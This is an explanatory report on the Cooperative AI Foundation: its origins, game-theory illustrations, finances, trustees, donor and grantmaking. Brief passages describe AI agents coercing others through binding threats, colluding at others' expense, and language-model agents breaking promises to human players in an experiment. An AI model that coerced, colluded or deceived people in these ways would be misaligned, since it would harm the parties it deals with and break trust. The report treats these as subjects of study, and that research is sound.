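# The Cooperative AI Foundation and the growth of cooperative AI research, 2021 to 2026

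## What cooperative AI is, and the state of the work in 2020

Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people, and how they can help people cooperate, when the parties want different things. Researchers had worked on parts of this for decades. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, published in December 2020, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues proposed treating it as a field of its own. Five months later, some of them announced the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a charity backed by a $15 million philanthropic commitment. Its task was field-building, which is spending meant to increase the number, skill and connections of the people working on a subject, beyond paying for particular results.

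The field is still loosely defined. *What is Cooperative AI?*, the opening unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, treats both the risks that arise when advanced AI systems interact and the use of AI to improve cooperation among people as part of the field. In *Cooperative AI: Three things that confused me as a beginner*, a member of the foundation's staff lists six descriptions of the field that they found while preparing for their job interview, and concludes that people in the field have not yet agreed on one.

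### A cooperation problem, worked through

Suppose two firms each send an AI agent to fetch data from the same server. Each firm is its agent's principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for. An agent can keep its requests to a fair share (cooperate) or take all the capacity it can (defect). The table gives the payoffs, with agent A's first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
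| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So A gets more by defecting whatever B does, and because the table is symmetric, the same is true for B. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

This is the prisoner's dilemma. In the general form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the four payoffs can be any numbers that rank in this order, from highest to lowest: the temptation to defect alone (here 5), the reward for mutual cooperation (3), the punishment for mutual defection (1), and the payoff of the lone cooperator (0). Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which neither player can gain by changing only its own move.

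A binding conditional promise helps here. If A can commit to cooperating exactly when B cooperates, B gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so B cooperates. Better information does not help, since each agent already knows everything it needs, and neither does talk, because an agent can break an ordinary promise without penalty.

Repeating the game can also sustain cooperation if each agent cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. If each round has a probability p of being followed by another, an agent that keeps cooperating expects a total of 3/(1 − p). One that defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperating is at least as good whenever p is one half or more. With these payoffs, this strategy can therefore sustain cooperation only between agents that are at least as likely as not to meet again.

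The dilemma lies between two extremes. In a game of pure coordination, whatever is better for one player is better for all, as when two drivers must choose the same side of the road. In a game of pure conflict, such as chess, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Everything between is a mixed-motive setting, where the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In the server example, each firm gains 2 when both move from defection to cooperation, but A can then gain another 2 by defecting, in which case B loses 3. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) distinguishes the three cases by the agents' rewards, which are identical in the cooperative case, typically sum to zero in the adversarial case, and are neither fully aligned nor strictly opposed in the mixed case.

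Pure conflict is rare. There are 144 distinct games in which two players have two moves each, counting only how each player ranks the outcomes, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, since two of them can usually gain by joining forces against the third.

### Agents and their skills

Most of the AI work on such games in 2020 used reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over the long run. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents this way in a shared environment. At every step, each agent observes part of the environment and picks an action, and the combined actions determine the next state and every agent's reward. Two simple learners in the server game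 would tend to end up defecting because each follows its own reward. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* describes how, without central control, groups of such agents generally have trouble finding the strategies that would let them benefit from working together.

A language-model agent is an AI agent that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to decide and act. Its behaviour can be harder to predict from a payoff table. People usually cooperate less with machines than with other people. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports an experiment in which 1,152 people played social dilemma games where the players could talk. The researchers gave their agents a selfish, a cooperative or a fair persona, and only the fair agents drew as much cooperation from people as other people did. Like the human players, the fair agents sometimes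 broke their promises. A cooperative persona is therefore not necessarily enough to bring out cooperation in others.

A good partner has cooperative intelligence, the skills an agent needs to achieve or promote cooperation, such as understanding others, communicating and making credible commitments. The Cooperative AI Foundation adopted a definition close to this in its first mission statement and added that the concept needed further research. The staff member prefers a more demanding definition, which requires the agent to reach its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and with many kinds of partner. This would exclude a skilled swindler, who could score well on the first definition.

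### What the field leaves to others

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish cooperative AI from AI alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what people intend. They call alignment a "vertical" problem, with a human principal above and a machine below, and cooperation a "horizontal" one, between two or more principals whose wishes all count. They take the parties' preferences as given and place alignment largely outside the field.

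Solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal one. If both agents in the server example are perfectly aligned with their firms, each will defect because that is best for its firm, and both firms will get 1 even though neither agent has malfunctioned.

This argument assumes a narrow sort of alignment, in which each agent serves only its own firm. If both agents instead aimed to maximise the two firms' combined payoff, the four outcomes would be worth 6, 5, 5 and 2 to each agent, and cooperating would be the better move whatever the other did. But each firm has to choose whether to deploy such an agent, and that choice has the same payoff table as the original game. A firm that deploys one while its rival keeps a selfish agent gets 0 and the rival gets 5, and if both keep selfish agents they get 1 each.

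Cooperation among the companies that build AI is a separate subject. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) concerns the risk that competitive pressure leads AI companies to take less care than they would all prefer. This too may well be a prisoner's dilemma, but the players are companies, and the remedies under discussion include law, regulation and industry standards. Cooperative AI research is about how to build AI agents that cooperate well and tools, from translation software to voting platforms, that help people cooperate.

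### The 2020 paper and the 2021 commentary

Eight people wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Allan Dafoe was at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Edward Hughes, Yoram Bachrach, Tantum Collins, Kevin McKee, Joel Leibo, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel were at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Larson was also at the University of Waterloo. Dafoe and colleagues sort the abilities that cooperation needs into four kinds and use a small game to show when each is needed. The first is understanding. Two researchers would both do best to work together on the same problem, but one does not know what the other prefers and guesses wrong, so both lose. The second is communication, which matters when understanding the payoffs is not enough. In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together or each settle for a hare,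 and either pattern is stable once both expect it. One hunter need only say "stag" to give both a reason to hunt it.

Communication can fail when interests conflict. In the game of chicken, each driver wants the other to swerve, and a driver who hears "I'm going straight" can pretend not to have heard. The drivers need commitment, the ability to make threats and promises that others believe, whether through a contract, a reputation at stake or a physical constraint. Institutions, the fourth capability, are the rules and norms that make the other three easier or change the game itself, such as conventions about which side to drive on, systems for rating sellers, and courts. The paper reviews existing AI research under each heading, from automated negotiation to auction design, and treats connecting these areas as the main task. It acknowledges that this is a bet on which conversations will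 prove productive.

Dafoe and colleagues also acknowledge that cooperative skills can be used for harm. Understanding a partner's weak points makes them easier to exploit, and an agent that can commit to a promise can also commit to a threat. Such abilities are called dual-use because they help with cooperation but also with deception, coercion or other harm. Still, they conjecture that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm. They argue that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone makes them, as when two chess players train equally hard. They add that larger cooperative structures have tended to do better than smaller parasitic ones in evolution and in history. The claim that coercive gains cancel out depends heavily on those gains being widely shared, and researchers who publish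 a method have little control over who uses it best. The Cooperative AI Foundation later adopted the more cautious aim of differential progress, which means advancing beneficial cooperative abilities faster than dual-use ones.

In May 2021, Dafoe, Bachrach, Larson and Graepel made the case to a wider readership in a *Nature* commentary, *Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground*, written with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. They argued that AI assistants and recommendation algorithms already interacted with billions of people a day while understanding very little about them, and that AI systems would soon interact with one another in traffic, markets and security. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, summarised the proposal in the Alignment Newsletter as a shift from autonomous systems in settings with no social element to systems that can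 promote mutually beneficial joint action.

The University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021) reports the commentary's claim that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. This is the important claim for a prospective funder, because if cooperative intelligence did emerge that way, there would be little need to fund it separately. In the later experiment with language-model agents, general-purpose models reached human levels of cooperation once researchers gave them the right persona, which suggests that some of the skill does emerge as a by-product. But two of the three personas fell short, and it took an experiment to find out which.

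### What was missing

Dafoe and colleagues thought that AI research had concentrated on making individual agents more capable, and that its most famous multi-agent results were in contests such as backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. There was a good technical reason to study two-player games of pure conflict. In these games, the strategy that does best against the worst possible opponent is also an equilibrium strategy, a computer can find it efficiently, and it guarantees a minimum expected payoff however the opponent plays. But agents can't learn to cooperate in these games, because one player's gain is always the other's loss.

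To check that the imbalance went beyond a few famous programs, they counted citations, using keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to classify papers. About 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research. They acknowledge that the keyword method is rough. The figures support a real difference between disciplines, but 10–15% falls short of dominance, and the claim of dominance rests mostly on the list of famous results.

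*Cooperating with machines* (2018) had noted the same gap, observing that most AI milestones involved either competing with people or working with them towards a shared goal, with little in between. By 2020 research had begun to shift, first towards games of pure common interest, such as the card game Hanabi, and more slowly towards mixed motives, with work on the alliance game Diplomacy and on tax policy. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) still described mixed-motive test environments as less systematically covered than purely cooperative or purely competitive ones, though this claim also helped justify the new environment it introduced.

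Researchers on multi-agent systems had already studied negotiation, auctions, norms and trust between software agents for decades, and Sarit Kraus had argued in 1997 for work on mixed motives in particular. Dafoe and colleagues found that this work lacked a common direction, a shared theory and vocabulary, and regular contact with the other sciences that study cooperation.

The subject also had no dedicated funder and no established way to train for it. A student could come to it through game theory, reinforcement learning or AI safety, but then had to learn the rest alone. Introductory material was slow to appear. After almost a year in the job, a member of the foundation's staff still found very little written for beginners.

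## How the foundation was set up, paid for and governed

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) began in May 2021 with a $15 million commitment from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. A philanthropic commitment is a donor's promise to give a stated sum, usually in yearly instalments, whereas an endowment is money a charity already holds and invests to live on the returns. An endowment of $15 million earning 4% a year would pay for $600,000 of work a year indefinitely. A commitment of the same size can pay for several times as much each year, but it runs out, and until the last instalment arrives, the charity depends on the donor being able and willing to pay.

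The Cooperative AI Foundation's website calls this money a "philanthropic commitment" in one place and a "philanthropic endowment" in another. *Cooperative AI Foundation*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, also calls it an endowment. That description conflicts with the Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, part of the public register of charities in England and Wales, which shows no endowment income in any year from 2022 to 2024 and less than £1,000 of investment income over the whole period.

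### The company and its first trustees

The foundation did not yet exist as a legal body when the donor promised the money. An archived copy of the Cooperative AI Foundation's first website lists five prospective trustees, the people who would be legally responsible for the charity. Allan Dafoe, Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz had all signed the *Nature* commentary. The other two were Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Ruairi Donnelly. Donnelly had co-founded the donor, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, so the donor had one of its own people on the board from the start.

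The founders set up the foundation on 30 June 2021 as a company limited by guarantee, a common form for British charities that has members instead of shareholders. Its trustees are also its directors. The founders amended its governing document in November 2022. The Charity Commission's *Governance COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* dates its registration as a charity to 12 December 2022, nineteen months after the announcement.

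The Charity Commission's *Governing document COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* gives the new charity two purposes. The first is to advance education and research, with a focus on cooperative intelligence in AI systems. The second is to protect public safety and health by promoting the safe use, development and regulation of AI. The mention of regulation leaves room for policy work alongside research grants.

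### Instalments, spending and reserves

The table covers the two and a half years to the end of 2024. The public register labels the first column "2022", but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* shows that it covers only the six months from 1 July, so its low spending is not a full year's figure. OpenCharities' *Cooperative Ai Foundation*, a copy of the register entry, still had no figures for 2025 in May 2026.

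| | July–December 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £2,423,943 | £1,970,726 | £2,368,177 |
| Spending | £91,509 | £2,345,257 | £1,731,887 |
| Grants, within spending | £12,750 | £1,811,577 | £1,028,238 |
| Grants as a share of spending | 14% | 77% | 59% |
| Reserves at year end | £2,459,138 | £2,084,607 | £2,720,897 |
| Cash at year end | £201,436 | £3,605,905 | £3,964,133 |
| Average number of employees | 3 | 5 | 6 |

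On 1 July 2022, almost fourteen months after the $15 million announcement, the foundation had funds of £126,704. By the end of 2022 it had recorded £2.42 million of income but had not yet received £2.26 million of it. It recorded £1.95 million from the donor in 2023 and £2.36 million in 2024.

The foundation records a gift as income once it has a right to the money, will probably receive it and can measure the amount. Had it held a firm right to the whole commitment, it would probably have recorded it all at once. Instead it recorded one instalment a year, which suggests that it did not yet have a right to the later ones. The donor may have attached conditions to them or simply set them aside for later years.

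From July 2022 to the end of 2024, the instalments came to £6.73 million (roughly $8.5 million). Over the same period the foundation spent £4.17 million (roughly $5.3 million), including grants awarded but not yet fully paid out. Not counting anything it spent in its first year, the foundation had used about a third of the headline sum three and a half years after the announcement.

The headline sum is hard to reconcile with the accounts. The trustees describe the 2023 instalment as part of a four-year commitment of £8.95 million. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* puts the four-year total at $11.4 million. These are almost certainly the same commitment, since £8.95 million comes to $11.4 million at the exchange rate of the 2024 instalment. Neither report explains why this is $3.6 million less than the headline figure.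 The auditors' opinion covers the income figures but not the trustees' narrative, where the four-year total appears.

The gift recorded in late 2022, worth about $3 million, may explain most of the $3.6 million difference. If the four years ran from 2023 to 2026, the gift came on top of the $11.4 million, for a total of about $14.4 million, and money for the foundation's first year could account for the rest. But the trustees do not give the start date, and if the four years began in 2022, most of the difference is still unexplained.

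Grants fell from 77% of spending in 2023 to 59% in 2024 because the foundation awarded £783,000 less and spent more on its own activities. Staff costs more than doubled, from £165,473 to £381,545, and spending on events rose from £148,313 to £249,931. The other 41% of spending included field-building work, such as a summer school, as well as overhead. General support costs such as accountancy and travel came to £19,806 in 2024, a figure reduced by a currency gain of £38,918.

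The foundation had enough money to fund more research in 2024 than it did. The trustees had expected to commit up to £1.57 million to new research that year if enough good proposals came in. They committed about £1.03 million, including doctoral fellowships, and the foundation's reserves grew by £636,290 over the year.

The foundation aims to keep at least three months' operating costs in reserve, which it put at about £150,000 in 2024, and it held eighteen times that amount. At the 2024 rate of spending, its reserves would have lasted about nineteen months without new income, which is useful protection for a charity with one donor. However, it kept the money in accounts that paid no interest. At 4%, the £3.6 million in cash it held at the start of 2024 would have earned about £144,000 over the year.

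### The donor and its money

The donor appears under different names in the foundation's announcements and accounts. It began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*. The foundation's trustees still called it Polaris in June 2024, but by March 2025 it was Macroscopic Ventures.

Macroscopic is a non-profit association in Basel. According to Swiss company data reproduced in OnlineInfo.ch's *Macroscopic Ventures*, its stated purpose is to improve the quality of life of future generations as much as possible, mainly through research on avoiding technological risks. The subjects it lists include AI, game theory, population ethics, and peace and conflict studies, and it may also work on animal welfare.

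In a brief statement on the Cooperative AI Foundation's first website, the donor explained the $15 million by describing its concern for future generations and saying that it supported the foundation's mission. It did not explain why it had chosen cooperation over other ways of helping future generations. A later description in the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* partly explains the choice, listing cooperative AI as a way to reduce existential risks from conflict, meaning conflicts that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. That is a good reason to study threats and bargaining between powerful AI systems, but a weaker one to fund translation software or voting platforms, which also fall within cooperative AI.

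The commitment is well within the donor's means. The donor had assets of about $200 million in July 2022 and gave about $30 million in grants in 2025, so a $3 million instalment is about a tenth of that year's giving. *Macroscopic Ventures*, its profile on the nonprofit jobs website Idealist, describes a team of 14 that puts up to $100 million a year into grants and investments. Separately from the foundation, the donor committed $3 million in September 2021 to a cooperative AI laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University.

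Some of its early money came from cryptocurrency. Donnelly was one of the first employees of Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda, and later chief of staff at Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. FTX offered early employees its new digital coin for 5 cents, weeks before public trading opened at $1. According to press reporting summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute, Donnelly asked FTX to exchange $562,000 of his salary for about 11.2 million coins, and FTX sent them to the Swiss charity as a grant at his request. They were worth about $11.2 million at the opening price. CryptoPotato, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that the charity made millions of dollars by selling coins and later invested in AI companies, including Anthropic.

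FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022 with part of the donor's assets still frozen on the exchange. This seriously tested the commitment, because at the end of December the foundation was still waiting for most of the income it had just recorded. The money arrived during 2023, when the foundation's cash rose by £3.4 million and the amount outstanding fell from £2.26 million to no more than £15,401. The donor then paid the next year's instalment.

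### Who makes the decisions

The trustees set the foundation's overall direction, appoint its executives and set their pay, approve its main policies and decide on spending above £200,000. They leave daily management to the executives. Grant applications go first to a grantmaking committee, which includes outside advisers and recommends whether to accept or reject each one. The trustees or the executives then make the final decision, depending on the size of the grant.

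According to the foundation's report for 2023, the trustees decided on grants above £200,000. By the report for 2024, that threshold had fallen to £50,000. The foundation recorded awards to nine recipients in 2023. If each award was a single grant, three were above £200,000 and eight were above £50,000. The board now makes the final decision on almost every research grant of ordinary size, which gives the trustees more control over the executives and makes the trustees' outside ties matter more.

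After the chief operating officer left in May 2023, the trustees created two joint leadership posts, both answering to the board. Lewis Hammond, who had been acting executive director, became research director, and David Norman joined as managing director that November.

### A new board and a first chief executive

The five founding trustees were still in place at the end of 2024. They had planned to recruit new members that year but did not manage it. They also acknowledged in both years' reports that they had no process for training new trustees. Most of the board then changed within about a year.

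| Trustee | Main position | Time on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Google DeepMind | Since June 2021; chair until May 2025 |
| Gillian Hadfield | Johns Hopkins University | Since June 2021; chair since May 2025 |
| Eric Horvitz | Microsoft | Founding trustee; left between July 2025 and May 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Founding trustee; left in March 2025 |
| Ruairi Donnelly | Macroscopic Ventures | Founding trustee; left in June 2025 |
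| Audrey Tang | Taiwan's cyber ambassador | Since May 2025 |
| Jesse Clifton | Macroscopic Ventures | Since June 2025 |
| Thore Graepel | Google DeepMind | Since October 2025 |

Tang had been Taiwan's first digital minister and helped build Join.gov.tw, a website where citizens take part in government decisions. Norman and Hammond (2025), in *Audrey Tang Joins Board of Trustees*, credit the site with results such as easier access to tax software and changes to cancer treatment rules. They hoped Tang would help connect the foundation's academic research with practical uses. None of the founding trustees had a comparable record of using technology to help large numbers of people reach agreement.

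Graepel's appointment strengthened the board's ties to the field's origins, because he had worked on both the 2020 paper and the *Nature* commentary. According to *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* (Norman and Hammond, 2025), he had recently returned to Google DeepMind to lead a team studying the world after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking.

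Horvitz's departure is harder to date. The report that Hadfield signed on 29 July 2025 lists him as a trustee with no resignation date, though it gives one each for Amodei and Donnelly. His name is missing from the register data of May 2026 and from the foundation's website in November 2026, so he had left by May. The foundation's blog has posts welcoming Tang and Graepel but none announcing the departure of Horvitz, Amodei or Donnelly.

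In the spring of 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation advertised for its first chief executive. The advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer*, offered £90,000 to £140,000 for someone who could set the foundation's direction for the next five years. In it, the foundation warned that advanced AI agents were entering society much sooner than it had expected, and that its activities, research priorities and even its understanding of cooperative AI might have to change. Candidates had to present their vision for the foundation to individual trustees before meeting the full board.

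The trustees chose Brigit Goebelbecker as the foundation's first CEO, starting in October 2026 (Fernández Ashman 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*). She had spent two years on strategy at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, while it grew from dozens of staff to hundreds. Before that she had helped launch a cybersecurity programme worth more than $100 million for New York City and co-founded a nonprofit that brings people into careers with a social purpose. Her experience is more in building organisations than in research on cooperation, and Hammond remains research director. Only nine other people, including Hammond, worked at the foundation in November 2026, so her appointment makes most sense if the trustees intend it to grow.

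### One donor, and trustees from AI companies

About 99% of the foundation's income came from Macroscopic in both 2023 and 2024. The next largest source, event funding, brought in £21,393 in 2023 and £7,038 in 2024. If Macroscopic lost interest in cooperative AI or lost its money, the foundation would have to shrink sharply once its reserves ran out. The foundation also has a reason to avoid work that Macroscopic might dislike, even if nobody at Macroscopic asks it to.

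The donor has kept its place on the board. Clifton, a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic, became a trustee on the day Donnelly resigned. The arrangement lets the donor see how the foundation uses its money and lets the other trustees learn early if the donor's priorities are changing. One vote in five cannot decide anything alone, but the donor has influence without it because it supplies nearly all the foundation's income and can decline to renew its funding. The reports for 2023 and 2024 do not mention Donnelly's connection with the donor.

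A different worry is that trustees who work for large AI companies could be slow to back research that might produce unwelcome findings about those companies' products or support rules that would cost them money. At the end of 2024, three of the five trustees worked for such companies: Dafoe at Google DeepMind, Amodei at Anthropic and Horvitz at Microsoft. The donor had also invested in Anthropic's first two large funding rounds, so two trustees had links to Anthropic.

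By November 2026 only two of the five trustees, Dafoe and Graepel, worked at AI companies, but both were at Google DeepMind. The lower number is an improvement, but the board is arguably less balanced, since two colleagues are more likely to share an interest than employees of three rival companies are. If both withdrew from a decision about Google DeepMind, three trustees would remain, one of them from Macroscopic.

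The main argument for having company researchers on the board is that they give the foundation access to leading AI companies. Part of the foundation's strategy is to get these companies to use findings from cooperative AI, and people who work there know whom to approach and what the companies would find useful. Google DeepMind has worked with the foundation, most visibly on a research contest in 2023. This shows access to researchers but is weaker evidence of influence over products, which the foundation's reports do not measure.

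The trustees are also unpaid, and they claimed no expenses in 2023 or 2024. The charity has a policy on trustees' conflicts of interest. Being unpaid removes one motive for making a biased decision, but it doesn't affect a trustee's loyalty to an outside employer.

The foundation relies on one donor but says it intends to find others. The trustees wrote in the 2023 report that they would present cooperative AI to other funders as a good use of their money, and the advertisement for a chief executive made "building a diversified funding base" part of the job. The clearest progress is a $10 million joint research fund, which the foundation announced in June 2026 in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. The fund brings new money into the field, but it is for outside researchers and may not help pay for the foundation's own salaries and events. Google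 DeepMind, one of the partners, employs two of the foundation's trustees.

Goebelbecker has little time to find more funding. Macroscopic's four-year commitment included the 2023 instalment, so it should run out by about the end of 2026, only months after she started, unless Macroscopic renews it.

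## What the foundation funds and how it chooses

By July 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) had published details of seventeen research grants, together worth about $3.7 million. They range from £10,000 for a doctoral student in London to $500,000 each for groups at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford.

The foundation judges proposals by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, and by whether they contribute to differential progress. It publishes a summary of each grant but not the reviewers' reasoning, so outsiders have to infer how a project met these criteria.

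### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

On its website, the Cooperative AI Foundation defines importance as the likelihood that research will contribute substantially to the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI, for the benefit of all. "Advanced" covers today's systems and those of the next 10 to 20 years. A major advance in game theory can therefore score badly on importance if it would not help anyone build more cooperative AI.

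Finale Doshi-Velez's project at Harvard has a clear claim to importance because it concerns humanitarian crises, where negotiators deal with several parties over many rounds. Standard models of coalition-building search for the best final grouping and mostly leave out how groups form. Doshi-Velez plans to use multi-agent reinforcement learning to develop strategies for forming coalitions, and language models to extract the key facts from negotiators' case files. She will test the method on lay users in invented scenarios and then on teams of working negotiators.

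Tractability is whether a research area lends itself to progress. Eugene Vinitsky of New York University devised a testable approach to the broad question of how an agent can quickly learn the norms of partners it has never met. He proposed to build a varied population of strategies that an agent can learn from a few interactions, and to steer the agent towards those with the shortest descriptions, which should be easier to learn and to coordinate on. The test is a game called Welfare Diplomacy, in which the agent does well if it joins strangers in stable coalitions that benefit their members, and if exploitative players cannot take advantage of it.

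Neglectedness is the degree to which useful work would not be done without the funder. Even a valuable problem is not neglected if several laboratories are racing to solve it, because one will probably succeed without the foundation's money. This test is the hardest to apply, because researchers good enough to fund usually have other funders. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), from a University of Washington group the foundation supports, lists eight other backers, including programmes at Amazon, Microsoft and Sony, and acknowledges a US defence contract. Some version of it would probably have existed without the foundation. Joseph Halpern's project at Cornell, which seeks a usable definition of intention for artificial agents, has no obvious commercial buyer, though a government science agency might have paid for it.

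The foundation's newest call for proposals, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, handles this better. Applicants to the call, a joint fund with several partners, must identify a failure of markets, coordination or incentives that makes companies unlikely to solve the problem, which is easier than predicting whether somebody else will pay for the work.

### Promises, threats and differential progress

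Differential progress means advancing beneficial abilities faster than dual-use ones. This is especially hard with commitment, because the ability that lets an agent keep a promise also lets it carry out a threat. In the server example, a binding promise lets both agents get 3 instead of 1, because A can no longer take 5 by breaking its word.

Now suppose A can attack B's system, at a cost of 1 to itself and 4 to B, and demands a payment of 2 for not doing so. If A cannot bind itself, B has no reason to believe the threat, because attacking after a refusal would only cost A 1. If A can bind itself, B does better to pay 2 than to lose 4. In both cases, commitment makes A do something it would not want to do when the time came. An automatic contract that enforces the promise could also enforce the threat.

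The outcome is worse if B has made its own binding commitment never to pay, because A then attacks and the two lose 5 between them. So the ability to make binding commitments can raise the agents' combined payoff from 2 to 6 in one situation and lower it from 0 to −5 in another.

One could permit only commitments that leave the other party no worse off than if the two had never met. That rules out the attack, but many cases are less clear. For example, a supplier that commits to stopping deliveries unless its customer pays more could be making a threat or quoting a price.

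The foundation has funded research on how commitment can help agents cooperate. Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes at Harvard received $140,000 to study games in which a leader commits to a strategy before the others respond, aiming to find commitments that lead the others to cooperate. Akbir Khan, then at University College London, received £10,000 to extend opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses its moves to influence what other agents learn. An agent can use this method to teach others either to cooperate or to give in.

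By 2025 the foundation was warning applicants that some cooperation research could also be harmful. In *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents*, it asks for secure ways for agents to make commitments and contracts. It also describes opponent shaping, and methods by which agents reward or punish one another, as potentially dual-use, and rules out work that adds more to the risks than to the benefits. In another description of a research area, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, the foundation says that how far differential progress is possible is still an open research question. This is candid but awkward, because the foundation is applying a test while paying researchers to find out how far any project can pass it.

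The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) gave Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, 639,830 kronor (roughly £50,000) to find practical ways to measure the capabilities that let AI systems coerce others and to model the risks at different levels of those capabilities. The grant summary gives credible commitment as an example of a capability that serves both coercion and cooperation. If Hatz finds that some abilities help agents reach agreements long before they make coercion much easier, developers will have a target. If agreement and coercion become easier together, safety will depend more on who has the systems and how they tend to behave. A developer could also misuse a good measure of coercive ability by training a system to score high on it.

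Mia Taylor's project at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, studies what systems tend to do, and in particular goals that involve other agents' interests, such as spite. If A gains half a point for every point B loses, it gains 2 points from the attack and loses 1, so it would attack without having bound itself to do so. Taylor is testing whether a model is more likely to acquire a goal during reinforcement learning if its earlier training data contained more behaviour consistent with that goal. Knowing how to avoid spite has fewer harmful uses than knowing how to make commitments, so projects like this one fit differential progress better.

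### The scope rules

The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for proposals, *Research Grants 2025*, covers problems that involve several AI agents, or several people and at least one AI agent. The foundation strongly prefers cases where the agents have different objectives, because it believes the most important cooperation failures arise there. For work on incentives, it does not expect to fund methods that give agents a shared reward or depend on controlling how everyone builds their agents. Such methods would fail in the server example, because neither firm has a reason to deploy an unselfish agent.

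The foundation also does not want agents to be unconditionally generous. Its *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism, on the grounds that few people would deploy an agent that others could easily exploit.

Aligning one agent with one principal is generally out of scope, even though it technically involves two agents. This follows the distinction Dafoe and colleagues drew between alignment and cooperation in 2020. Research on helping people cooperate to build AI is not necessarily in scope either, because the foundation focuses on AI for cooperation.

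The Cooperative AI Foundation is unlikely to fund commercially valuable work because such work can usually attract money elsewhere. Its *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation* applies this rule to any tool that companies could be expected to develop, and excludes most work on social media, self-driving cars and market efficiency. The rule is sensible for a small funder, but a company may build a profitable negotiation tool without studying what happens when thousands of copies bargain with one another. Applicants could still propose that study if they separate it from the product.

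The foundation wants results that will last, so it is wary of theory with very restrictive assumptions and of experiments that depend on temporary features of current systems. It writes in *Information Asymmetries and Transparency* that it does not expect to fund work on agents that must coordinate without any previous interaction, because it thinks few crucial problems take that form. Vinitsky's work narrowly avoids this exclusion because the agents get a few interactions first.

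Caltech's *Cooperative AI Research Grants 2025*, a notice to the university's researchers, lists the eight areas of the 2025 call.

| Research area | Examples of relevant work |
|---|---|
| Cooperation-relevant capabilities (high priority) | Measuring what AI systems can do that affects cooperation, and how they come to be able to do it |
| Cooperation-relevant propensities (high priority) | Measuring what systems tend to do, such as favouring fair outcomes or taking revenge |
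| Incentivising cooperation among AI agents | Contracts, norms and sanctions that work on selfish agents |
| AI for facilitating human cooperation | Tools for negotiation, collective decisions and the design of institutions |
| Collusion | Agents that cooperate at the expense of others |
| Monitoring and controlling networks of agents | Instability, shared weaknesses, and goals that appear only in groups |
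| Information asymmetries and transparency | Ways for agents to reveal and verify private information |
| Multi-agent security | Weaknesses that arise only when several AI systems interact |

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks of Agents and Emergent Properties* names six of these as priority areas, leaving out collusion and multi-agent security. Both high-priority areas are largely about measurement. That makes sense for a funder committed to differential progress, because advancing good abilities faster than dangerous ones requires being able to tell them apart.

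### Four deadlines and three grants

The Cooperative AI Foundation made its first grants before it had an application process. In its *Announcements*, it reported grants to new laboratories at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford and told other researchers that it could not yet take applications, except for small sums in urgent or exceptional cases. Picking well-known researchers let the foundation start quickly but did not help it find people it did not already know.

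Grantmaking grew quickly in 2023, and the foundation comfortably beat its target. At the end of that year, it opened a new application process with four deadlines a year. Staff screened the proposals, outside experts reviewed the better ones, and a committee of advisers made the final recommendations.

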